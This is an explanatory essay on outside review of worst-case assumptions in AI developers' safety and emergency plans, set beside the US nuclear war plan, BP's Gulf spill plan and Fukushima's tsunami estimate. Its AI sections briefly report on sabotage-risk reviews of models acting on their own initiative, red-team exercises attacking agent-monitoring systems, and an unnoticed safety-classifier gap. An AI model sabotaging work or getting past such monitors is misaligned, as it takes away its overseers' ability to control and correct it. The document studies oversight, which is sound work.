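# Independent review of worst-case assumptions in AI developers' contingency and deployment plans

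## What the plans are and what a reviewer tests

In an independent review of worst-case assumptions, people who did not write a plan examine its assumptions about how bad an event could get and how well the organisation would cope. In artificial intelligence, most of these plans belong to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades developers on safety, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the European company Mistral.

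A developer's *deployment plan* is its decision to release a model or use it internally, along with the reasons and safeguards for that decision. Internal use counts because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Thieves could copy it, or it could corrupt research that the company's staff have delegated to it. Internal use can also come before outside scrutiny. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment.

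A *contingency plan* covers what an organisation intends to do if a foreseen bad event happens, such as a theft or the failure of a safeguard. The *emergency-response plan* is the part that specifies who does what in the first hours and days, including who may order a model offline and who phones the government.

A decision to release a model often relies on those emergency arrangements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, lists fast detection of misuse, and action on it, among the measures that could support an argument that a model will not help small groups cause a catastrophe. If nobody is ready to act on an alarm, that argument is much weaker, and the decision to release the model had less support than it seemed to.

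### Where to find the plans

The best-known documents are *safety frameworks*, standing policies in which a developer commits to test for certain dangerous abilities and to have protections ready if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares them. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's strongest performance during testing. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment.

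A framework sets rules for decisions that the developer has yet to make. The decisions themselves appear in system cards and risk reports. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why it is proceeding. Anthropic has committed to publish one every three to six months. Each report must cover the threat models (descriptions of who or what could cause harm, with which resources and by which route), the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in force and their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

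This is about as close as the public gets to seeing a deployment plan with its reasoning. Anthropic redacts some information from the public version, but it has committed to disclosing that each redaction exists and to sharing the full text with at least 200 employees.

Emergency arrangements are much harder to see. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares published frameworks with the four phases of China's emergency planning (prevent, warn, respond, recover) and finds that they closely match the first two. Companies largely keep their plans for responding to an event already under way in internal incident procedures. Yet in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) see a need for comprehensive protocols for this stage.

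The most direct public evidence about those procedures comes from the Future of Life Institute's company survey. It asked which of five elements each developer had in place:

- a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or restrict particular functions quickly
- at least one full live drill in the past twelve months
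- a written plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour communication protocol with the relevant government agencies

Z.ai, which has no published framework, gave the fullest answer, ticking all five boxes. OpenAI answered in writing instead, saying it has formal incident-response plans and on-call rotations, and that it had used its rollback mechanism the year before, when an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. All of these answers are self-reported. In October 2026, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, reported crisis exercises that were also private.

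### The two halves of a worst-case assumption

A *worst-case assumption* is a planner's statement of the most severe event, or the poorest performance of safeguards, that the plan has to withstand. It covers the event itself, such as how skilled the attackers are or how fast the damage spreads. It also covers the organisation's response, including whether the safeguard will work and, if it doesn't, how long it will take someone to notice and fix it.

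Planners can foresee an event and still be wrong about how well their safeguards will handle it. Anthropic had long foreseen that people might seek a model's help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its protections included classifiers, automated filters meant to catch such use. According to a personal blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in that report that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic revised its past assessment of that threat for the worse, though its rating went no higher than "low". Its mistake was to believe that the filters covered what they should and that someone would soon find out if they did not.

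Some invented numbers show how much such a belief can matter. Suppose planners assume that a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, so that one gets through. Now suppose that, unknown to them, a tenth of all requests bypass the filter. Everything dangerous in that tenth gets through, plus one in a hundred of the rest:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

That is about 11 requests in every 100, nearly eleven times what the planners allowed for, even though the attackers are no more numerous or skilled than in the original plan. A reviewer who asked only whether the threat was severe enough would have missed this increase.

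The halves also depend on each other, because the event determines whether a response is fast enough. Returning a model to an earlier version within twelve hours is a good response to a fault that does its harm over weeks, but it is too slow for one that does its harm in an afternoon, and it does nothing about a copy of the model that has already been stolen.

### Plan review, model evaluation and compliance audit

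Reviewing a plan's assumptions is different from evaluating a model or auditing compliance, though the three are easy to confuse. Model evaluators set a model tasks and record what it can do, or what it tends to do without being told to. Compliance auditors check whether a company has followed its own rules. Anthropic, for example, has promised to commission a third-party check about once a year on whether it kept to its policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and provides separately for outside review of the substance of risk reports.

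A plan reviewer starts from the developer's conclusion and looks for the assumptions that, if false, would change that conclusion. A company could measure its model accurately, follow every step of its procedure, and still release the model on the unexamined assumption that staff would notice a broken safeguard within a day. A model evaluator would have no reason to check that assumption, and an auditor would check it only if the procedure required the company to test it.

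The 2026 entries in *Updates*, the nonprofit METR's list of its publications, show the difference between evaluating a model and reviewing a risk report. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release. It separately reviewed four risk reports, or sections of them, between March and early November.

In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurement of the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task the model can complete. METR had not made that measurement for the review, and it was one of many inputs. The reviewers also read five passages missing from the public version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

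A reviewer can accept all the evidence in a report and still think its threat model too narrow. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic report. It had no issue with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, but it objected to the argument because AI research might speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it, and that could add to the threat.

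Brundage and colleagues give a general reason why evaluation cannot replace plan review. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and a company's governance, and they call judging the whole from one component an abstraction error. Their proposal, "frontier AI auditing", would combine all three jobs, with auditors checking a company's claims as well as measuring its practices against outside standards. The jobs therefore differ in the questions reviewers ask, and a single team may well ask all of them. The distinction matters most when a developer reports that outsiders have "tested" or "audited" a model, since either word can be accurate even if nobody has examined the plan.

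### Why planners are badly placed to check themselves

People who have built a system together tend to agree about how it works, and they don't list their shared beliefs as assumptions. At Anthropic, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Under the company's policy, colleagues then review it for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. This helps, but colleagues are likely to catch a bad calculation sooner than a mistaken belief they hold themselves.

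A trial from 2025 gives some evidence that review changes premises as well as wording. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models might take harmful actions on their own initiative. An internal team and METR each reviewed the draft over several rounds. Both eventually endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low, though they doubted some of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues report that they substantially revised their threat models during this process, but they credit the drafting as well as the reviews, so it isn't possible to say how much the reviewers alone achieved.

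Planners also want their plans approved. Anthropic acknowledges that work on reducing risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide both whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Even when everyone is honest, a doubt that would delay a launch has to meet a higher standard of proof than one that would not.

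An assumption can also lose its caveats as a plan is redrafted. Someone writes "we expect to detect this within a day" in a first draft, the next author copies the figure without the "expect", and a year later people treat it as a known property of the system. Even a correct statement goes out of date. An Anthropic risk report describes the company's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically when a key one no longer holds. Developers could apply the same rule to their own plans.

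Brundage and colleagues say that companies that assess themselves are "checking their own homework", and they point to the poor record of self-assessment in other industries. Several of them work for METR and other organisations that assess AI developers, so they have some stake in the conclusion. Outside review also has a drawback, because planners know far more about their systems than any newcomer does.

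### Outside and embedded reviewers

An *outside reviewer* works for another organisation, such as an evaluator, auditor or regulator. An *embedded reviewer* works inside the developer but did not write the plan, and may be an employee or someone posted there. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which wrote the internal review in the 2025 trial, is embedded.

Some recent work falls in between. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, alongside an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses and directly tested the response half of an assumption by trying to get past the safeguard. These placements may become more formal. In November 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish referred to "embedded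 third-party evaluators" as part of a company commitment, in remarks carried by Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the longest public series of such reviews of any outside reviewer. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Most of its money comes from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no payment from AI companies but accepts substantial free use of their models.

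METR also introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. When it reviews a developer's risk report, it is partly reviewing an approach it helped design, and on some premises it may be less independent of the planners than its separate funding suggests.

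## The US nuclear war plan and the few outsiders who examined it

In 1960 American military planners wrote the country's first comprehensive plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Its first version was called SIOP-62, after fiscal year 1962. The SIOP was a contingency plan for about the worst event anyone could foresee, and for most of the next thirty years hardly anybody outside the planning staff could test its assumptions. Much of the public record exists because the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has spent decades getting the papers declassified. These papers show serious faults in some of the assumptions, and how a few outsiders managed to examine them.

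### One plan and its arithmetic

In the 1950s, Army, Navy and Air Force commanders planned their nuclear strikes separately and often aimed at the same targets. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), proposed a single plan and a single target list in August 1959. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) quotes Twining's view that winning a general war mattered so much that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side". The Navy suspected an Air Force takeover, but a year later President Eisenhower gave the planning to a new joint staff at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that operated most of the long-range nuclear forces. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also directed the new staff.

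The Joint Chiefs required the weapons needed for each target to have at least a 75 percent chance of reaching the point of release. A draft that Burr reconstructs from censored text also called for a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites. The planners exceeded the delivery minimum, averaging 85 percent according to a SAC history published in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007). Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that delivery assurance was 97 percent for 202 of the targets.

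A planner raises that percentage by sending more weapons. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving. Two weapons then give an 84 percent chance that at least one gets through, but for 97 percent the planner needs four:

1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974

On average, 2.4 of the four would reach a target that one might have destroyed. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research chief, told the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that lowering a 90 percent damage requirement to 70 percent would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. The formula above gives the same result. Reducing the allowed chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred takes twice as many weapons, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

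By April 1961 the full force had 3,240 weapons for 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The target list was essentially the same whether the United States struck first or retaliated, and regardless of which communist countries had joined the war. In the best-known objection, General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, asked Power whether the planners could leave China out if it wasn't fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". The exchange comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the briefings, but Shoup's written protest on the same point survives.

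### Approval without the target list

SIOP-62's planners created a special secrecy category for it, Extremely Sensitive Information, on top of the usual top-secret classification. Even the officials who approved the plan saw little of it. The defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the senior field commanders met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960 to decide whether to adopt it. In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Burke told the Navy's leadership afterwards that the group had approved it based on Power's presentation, under great pressure and without studying the plan. The target list wasn't available yet. Burke accepted the decision, partly because Navy officers had worked on the plan. But he wanted a separate group in Washington to test it in a war game, because he thought having the planning staff run the game "smacks of their inspecting themselves".

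The Navy ran its own war game, and the result was less outside scrutiny. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) reports that when the findings reached Omaha in August 1961, Power thought the Navy's assumptions unrealistic. He also complained that civilian organisations had taken part and learned about the tactics, strengths and weaknesses of American forces. He stopped the planning staff's own hand-played games and had their material destroyed. The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked, but the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from future games of current war plans.

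Some of this secrecy was justified, because an enemy who knew the bombers' routes and timing, or which defences worried their crews, could have prepared for them. But the critics were mostly disputing how much damage was enough and how many people would die, and an enemy could have done little with the answers. Because the planners kept everything in one compartment, they shielded the plan's weak parts from scrutiny along with its sensitive ones.

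### Kistiakowsky in Omaha

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who was Eisenhower's science adviser, gained access a month before the approval meeting. George Rathjens, who went with him, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the Navy's Burke had helped arrange the trip because he feared the Air Force would use the plan to strengthen its position. Power's staff cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense", in the words of a historian whom Burr cites.

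SAC's computing power had been one of the arguments for putting the planning staff in Omaha, and the planners stressed how objective their procedure was and how much of it they had given to computers. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reported that so many steps involved judgement that the calculations seemed of very secondary importance. For two important parts of the plan, the staff worked out answers by machine and then redid the work by judgement. A Navy inquiry that autumn found that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of the targeting job.

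Kistiakowsky also criticized the damage criteria. The planners counted only blast damage and left out heat, fire and fallout, so they assigned more weapons than they needed. Under their rules, a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945, required three 80-kiloton weapons. They assigned as many as five weapons to some military targets even in a retaliatory strike, when the Soviet bombers might already have left. Kistiakowsky warned that if later plans also assigned weapons inefficiently, the planners' own calculations would produce "evidence" that the country had too few.

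He still recommended putting the plan into effect, as the best anyone could expect in the circumstances, and reviewing the methods before the next one. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me". Historians know of the remark from a record of a telephone call between the aide and Burke, but the record has since gone missing from the Navy's archives.

Eisenhower's authority had got Kistiakowsky the briefings, but the president had only two months left in office, and his term ended before anyone had to act on the findings. The outgoing defence secretary, Thomas Gates, forwarded the report to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, his last day. According to Strategic Air Command, the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders made similar complaints, but Power still considered the existing guidance good enough for the next plan. That plan, SIOP-63,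 replaced the single massive strike with five attack options, but planners still had to achieve a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to nuclear sites.

Power and his colleagues wanted near-certainty of destroying each enemy missile or bomber base, because one that survived an attack could kill millions of Americans. Data on the new missiles were so scarce that even Burke thought it reasonable, for the time being, to back them up with bombers. Field commanders added that they could not risk sparing targets until American forces were safe enough from attack to strike later.

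Even so, the extra weapons provided less safety than the percentages implied. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a Joint Chiefs report from June 1961, which estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces. American intelligence did not yet know where the Soviet Union was putting its long-range missiles, so aiming a fourth weapon at a known airfield did nothing to reduce the threat from undiscovered launch sites.

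### Ellsberg's question

In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst on loan to the Pentagon, wanted the Joint Chiefs to change the nuclear war plan. He had no authority over them, but he had briefed President Kennedy's new national security adviser on the war plans and was able to draft a question that Robert Komer, a White House aide, sent in Kennedy's name. The question was how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the plans for general war were "carried out as planned".

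Ellsberg explains the wording of his question in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009). Air Force planners had told him that nobody had ever worked out the total deaths, and he expected the Joint Chiefs either to admit this or to improvise a figure that he could show was too low. Either answer would have helped the defence secretary press for changes. He asked about only two countries so that the Joint Chiefs could not ask for time to work out casualties in, say, Albania. He told The Real News Network that "as planned" meant without significant Soviet interference, so they could not reply that the toll would depend on how many bombers got through.

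They answered within about a week. Their graph began at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and radiation. Ellsberg then drafted a second question, asking about deaths in the rest of the world. The reply added roughly 100 million in eastern Europe, possibly another 100 million in western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral neighbours such as Finland, Afghanistan and India. The total came to about 600 million, excluding deaths from any Soviet retaliation.

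Ellsberg is the only witness to those two documents. Burr (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the documentary record elusive, though many Pentagon papers from those years are still unprocessed. The June 1961 report on a war over Berlin gives lower figures of 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese deaths from a full attack. But Kaplan found an estimate in Burke's papers of 285 million dead and 40 million injured in the two countries, which fits Ellsberg's graph well. This independently supports the size of the first answer, while the figure of 600 million depends on Ellsberg's memory.

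Ellsberg's informants were partly wrong about the lack of estimates. A secret committee of the National Security Council had been calculating the effects of nuclear war since early in Eisenhower's presidency, and its 1958 report estimated that 196 million people in the communist countries would die within thirty days. Evidently the people who chose the targets worked so separately from those who estimated the deaths that some planners did not know any estimate existed. Ellsberg needed less technical information than Kistiakowsky had seen in Omaha, but he had to ask in the president's name and word his question so that it was hard to evade.

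Ellsberg had hoped the answers would embarrass the Joint Chiefs, but they didn't. In May 1961, however, the Pentagon sent the Chiefs a memorandum he had drafted, asking for ways to hold forces in reserve and to avoid striking cities or whole countries. Burr counts it among the first high-level attempts to make the plan more flexible.

### Why the planners left out fire

All these estimates were probably too low, because they excluded deaths from fire. A large nuclear weapon can start so many fires at once that they merge into a firestorm, which may cover a much larger area than the blast destroys. Burke, Gates and Kistiakowsky had all pointed out the omission in 1960.

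Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford, wrote *Whole World on Fire* (2004) to explain why US nuclear planners left fire damage out of their estimates for so long. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) sets out the argument alongside declassified documents. After the Second World War, Air Force analysts thought of bomb damage mainly as blast damage, and they developed a numerical scale for how well different structures would withstand blast. The nuclear tests of the 1950s refined the scale. Testers made one famous test house highly fire-resistant so that flames would not spoil the blast measurements. As each round of research improved the analysts' blast predictions, fire looked more unpredictable by comparison.

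In June 1961 the planning staff told its critics in writing that firestorms "may or may not occur." It said Nagasaki had burned without a firestorm, a claim Eden disputes. Two decades later the physicist Harold Brode, working under a Pentagon contract, developed a way to predict fire damage that he considered as reliable as the methods for blast. The staff's deputy director, Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, cancelled the research in the early 1990s. He told Eden that "fire is gravy," meaning that it only added to the damage and nobody needed to measure it.

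In *Whole World on Fire*, a review in Physics Today, the physicist Zimmerman (2005) rejected what he took to be a charge of conspiracy. He pointed out that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably before the 1980s, and attributed the rest to secrecy, pressure and ordinary government inertia. He also thought Eden's comparisons used explosions too close to the ground, which makes blast look weaker than it would be in a competently planned attack. He and Eden agree more about causes than he allows, since habits that an organisation keeps reinforcing are a kind of inertia. The lack of methods accounts well for the early decades, but it doesn't explain why Colley stopped the work once a method existed. Even without a method, planners had to put some value for fire damage in their estimates, and for about thirty years they in effect put zero.

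Assuming zero fire damage was cautious for a planner whose worst case was a surviving missile base, because any fire would add to the destruction, but it was the most optimistic assumption possible for someone worried about civilian deaths. The planners likewise counted no damage from weapons that missed their targets, although Burke observed that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

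Their fallout estimates were inconsistent in a similar way. Planners assigned several weapons to a target in case some failed when they calculated whether they would destroy it, but they assumed that only one would explode at each aiming point when they estimated how much radiation would drift over friendly countries. They also ignored fallout from Soviet weapons. SAC claimed in its history of the second plan that the first, SIOP-62, stayed within the radiation limits, but admitted in its history of SIOP-62, which Burr (2007) summarises, that the doses would have exceeded them. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned the Joint Chiefs that "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy".

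In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg argues that counting fire would have doubled the death toll to a billion or more (passage reproduced in Milan 2018, *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*). This is a rough guess, because firestorms might well double the area of destruction, but many of the people inside it were already counted as victims of fallout. It is much less doubtful that leaving out fire made the estimate too low. In a 1969 study, the government acknowledged that its figures were underestimates because they counted only blast.

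Smoke from burning cities would also affect the climate, which nobody in 1961 had considered. Scientists began to study this effect only in the 1980s, and planners who didn't count fires had no reason to ask about the smoke. Burr cites a recent projection that a large nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, most of them far from any target.

### Proud Prophet and the Miller review

Richard Nixon issued a directive in 1974 calling for smaller nuclear options, and Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan both demanded fewer civilian casualties, yet the planning staff's options still used large numbers of weapons into the 1980s. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) attributes this partly to a lack of civilian scrutiny of the staff itself.

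In June 1983 the Pentagon tested its ideas about limited war in a war game called Proud Prophet. An encyclopedia entry, *Proud Prophet*, describes an unusual design in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could play. An independent observer, the "Thucydidean Chronicler", moved between the two sides and recorded how they made decisions. The organisers wanted players to face an ambiguous threat and to find out how their early choices affected a long war.

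The political scientist Paul Bracken gives the best-known account of the game's outcome in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Limited nuclear strikes, meant to persuade the Soviet side to stop, led to an all-out exchange that killed half a billion people at the outset. Bracken believes the shock ended official enthusiasm for several such strategies. One run of one game can't establish how likely that outcome is, and most popular descriptions of it go back to Bracken. But the game did test whether the enemy would understand a limited strike as limited, which no table of targets could do. SAC's historians had raised a similar doubt in 1964, writing that no one could know whether Soviet leaders would accept the reasoning behind McNamara's options.

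A reviewer who had every official instruction could still have missed how the planners applied them. *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Eden, 2020) reports that the staff kept its own translation of its orders, the "Blue Book", and that higher levels of government did not know for many years that it existed. A reviewer could find out what the plan would do only by looking at which weapons the planners had assigned to which targets.

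A review of the whole targeting process ran from November 1989 to May 1991. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, led the civilian side. Kaplan's book *The Bomb* (2020) credits Miller's small staff, backed by the defence secretary, with obtaining the planners' detailed assignments and asking why they had aimed so many weapons at the same places. Much of that story comes from the participants, and other accounts give the military more of the credit. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that military leaders had asked for the review, while congressional auditors were told that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had started it together.

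The planners dropped their targets in eastern Europe, and by January 1992 the Pentagon had cut its list of nuclear targets by more than a third since 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). It had reduced the list only twice before in 45 years, and never so deeply. Not all of these cuts were due to the review, because the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe had collapsed in the meantime and many of the old targets no longer belonged to an enemy.

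The auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), as it was then called, had less access than Miller. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991) describes the targeting process step by step, but because the Pentagon had withheld the policy documents and the details of the plan, the auditors could not fully verify that the process worked as officials said. They were told that the review had brought significant changes to the planners' guidance, but nobody would tell them what the changes were.

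## Oil spill, tsunami and pandemic plans that went unchallenged

Secrecy kept most outsiders from seeing the American nuclear war plan, but it explains much less about why the plans for three later disasters went unchallenged. BP had filed its oil spill plan with a federal regulator, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant answered to a government safety agency, and the British government had published its pandemic strategy. In each case, someone outside the planning team had the authority to object, and official inquiries later identified much of what that person could have found.

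### BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion wrecked the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in water about a mile deep. Eleven people died, and oil escaped from the sea floor for 87 days. BP had filed a 583-page response plan for the region in June 2009.

US rules require such a plan to give a worst-case discharge, the largest daily flow the company must prepare for. BP also stated how much oil its contractors' skimming vessels could collect. The first two figures in the table below are from the plan, as reported in *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. The last two are from *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* by BOEM, the federal bureau that manages offshore energy leasing. The final figure is an average calculated from BOEM's total.

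| | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Worst-case blowout at an exploratory well | 250,000 |
| Skimming capacity | 491,721 |
| Actual flow from the well | 53,000–62,000 |
| Oily water actually skimmed, averaged over 87 days | about 9,500 |

BP's plan allowed for a high enough daily flow. The well released about a quarter of that amount each day, and at the rate BP had assumed, the whole spill of 4.9 million barrels would have escaped in under three weeks. PEER, a campaign group for public employees in environmental agencies, was wrong about the daily flow when it complained of "wildly optimistic projections" of a spill's maximum size.

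The plan overestimated how much oil the skimmers could collect. On paper, they could collect about eight times as much as came out. The response involved more than 6,000 vessels and nearly 48,000 people, but the skimmers collected only 827,251 barrels of liquid. That would have been 17 percent of the spill if it had all been oil, but much of it was water, and federal scientists estimated that skimming recovered about 3 percent of the spill.

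Planners calculate capacity figures of this kind by multiplying a skimmer's pumping rate by 20 percent to allow for darkness, waves and thick oil, so a machine rated at 10,000 barrels a day counts as 2,000. The formula doesn't account for how much oil the skimmer will encounter, and oil rising from a mile down reaches the surface as a wide, broken slick.

BP was no better prepared to stop the flow. According to the official commission's account, in a passage reproduced by the drilling contractors' association IADC, the company's only tested technique for a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months. Within a week of the explosion, its engineers were adapting shallow-water equipment and designing new devices. The plan's worst-case figure covered only the daily flow, although the size of a spill also depends on how long it lasts.

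The Minerals Management Service, the regulator that approved the plan, could have checked all this. Mother Jones' *BP's Gulf Plan* (2010) lists errors its officials let through, including walruses, sea otters and seals named as local wildlife, though none of them live in the Gulf. Five oil companies had used the same small Texas subcontractor for their plans, according to a news report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Four of the five plans mentioned walruses, and three gave a phone number for a marine scientist who had died in 2005. Representative Ed Markey told the companies' chiefs that the only technology they seemed to rely on was "the Xerox machine", at a hearing quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform.

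Removing the famous walruses from the wildlife list would not have changed BP's capacity figure, but their presence suggests that no official had read the plan closely. A close reader would have found more serious problems. Elsewhere in the plan, BP gave a lower skimming capacity of 339,207 barrels a day and listed storage for fewer than 300,000 barrels. At the higher of the two rates, the skimmers would have filled every tank in about fifteen hours.

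The regulator also had a reason not to look closely, because it collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling as well as policing safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission called this a conflict of interest dating from the agency's creation in 1982.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, blamed complacency in both government and industry. It recommended that the Coast Guard and the federal environmental and ocean agencies also review and approve spill plans, and that the public have a chance to comment first. The government split up the old regulator, and the new safety agency, BSEE, promised in *NTL 2012-N06* (2012) to judge whether a company's whole strategy could contain and recover a worst-case spill. BSEE also encouraged companies to plan for a blowout that keeps flowing,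 but it would still consider calculated skimming capacity among other factors.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that had reached a nearby port in 1960. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

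In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tested a more pessimistic assumption. Six years earlier, a government panel had warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. The engineers took the fault that had caused a deadly tsunami further north in 1896 and moved it south in their model. The modelled wave reached 15.7 metres.

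On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The tsunami that followed reached roughly 15 metres at the site and flooded the emergency generators and switchgear, and three reactors melted down. This was a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the 15.7-metre estimate in June 2008. The following month he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question before the company built any defences. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not receive the estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. But NISA had learned in 2009 of a lower estimate, based on a tsunami in the year 869, that also exceeded the design height, and it did not order new protection. TEPCO's delay in reporting the higher estimate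 therefore accounts for only part of the failure.

TEPCO's managers regarded the 15.7-metre wave as hypothetical because it depended on an earthquake nobody had observed in that location. Japanese courts later acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, finding the underlying forecast too uncertain to have obliged them to shut the plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, argued that the accident was preventable and pointed to cheaper precautions than a shutdown, such as moving the emergency generators uphill or into watertight rooms. It also noted evidence that huge tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years. A plant meant to run for forty years would therefore have roughly a 4 percent chance of meeting one, which is high for an event that could melt three reactors.

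Other officials had worked out what such a wave would do. *Lessons from Fukushima*, from the campaign group Greenpeace International, describes reports published since 2008 by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organisation, a technical body supporting NISA. In one calculation, for reactors similar in size to two of Fukushima's, a 15-metre tsunami overtopped a 13-metre breakwater, the plant lost all electricity and the core melted. Fukushima's own breakwater was 5.5 metres high. The calculation did not show how likely such a wave was, but TEPCO had evidence about that. A reviewer with access to both could have combined the calculation with TEPCO's evidence.

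Japan's parliament set up its first independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate the Fukushima accident. NAIIC called it a "profoundly manmade disaster". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that, after 900 hours of hearings, the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes NAIIC's finding that TEPCO worked very closely with the regulators and had great influence over them. Regulators can also delegate checks openly, as American aviation officials did when they let Boeing handle parts of the 737 MAX's certification.

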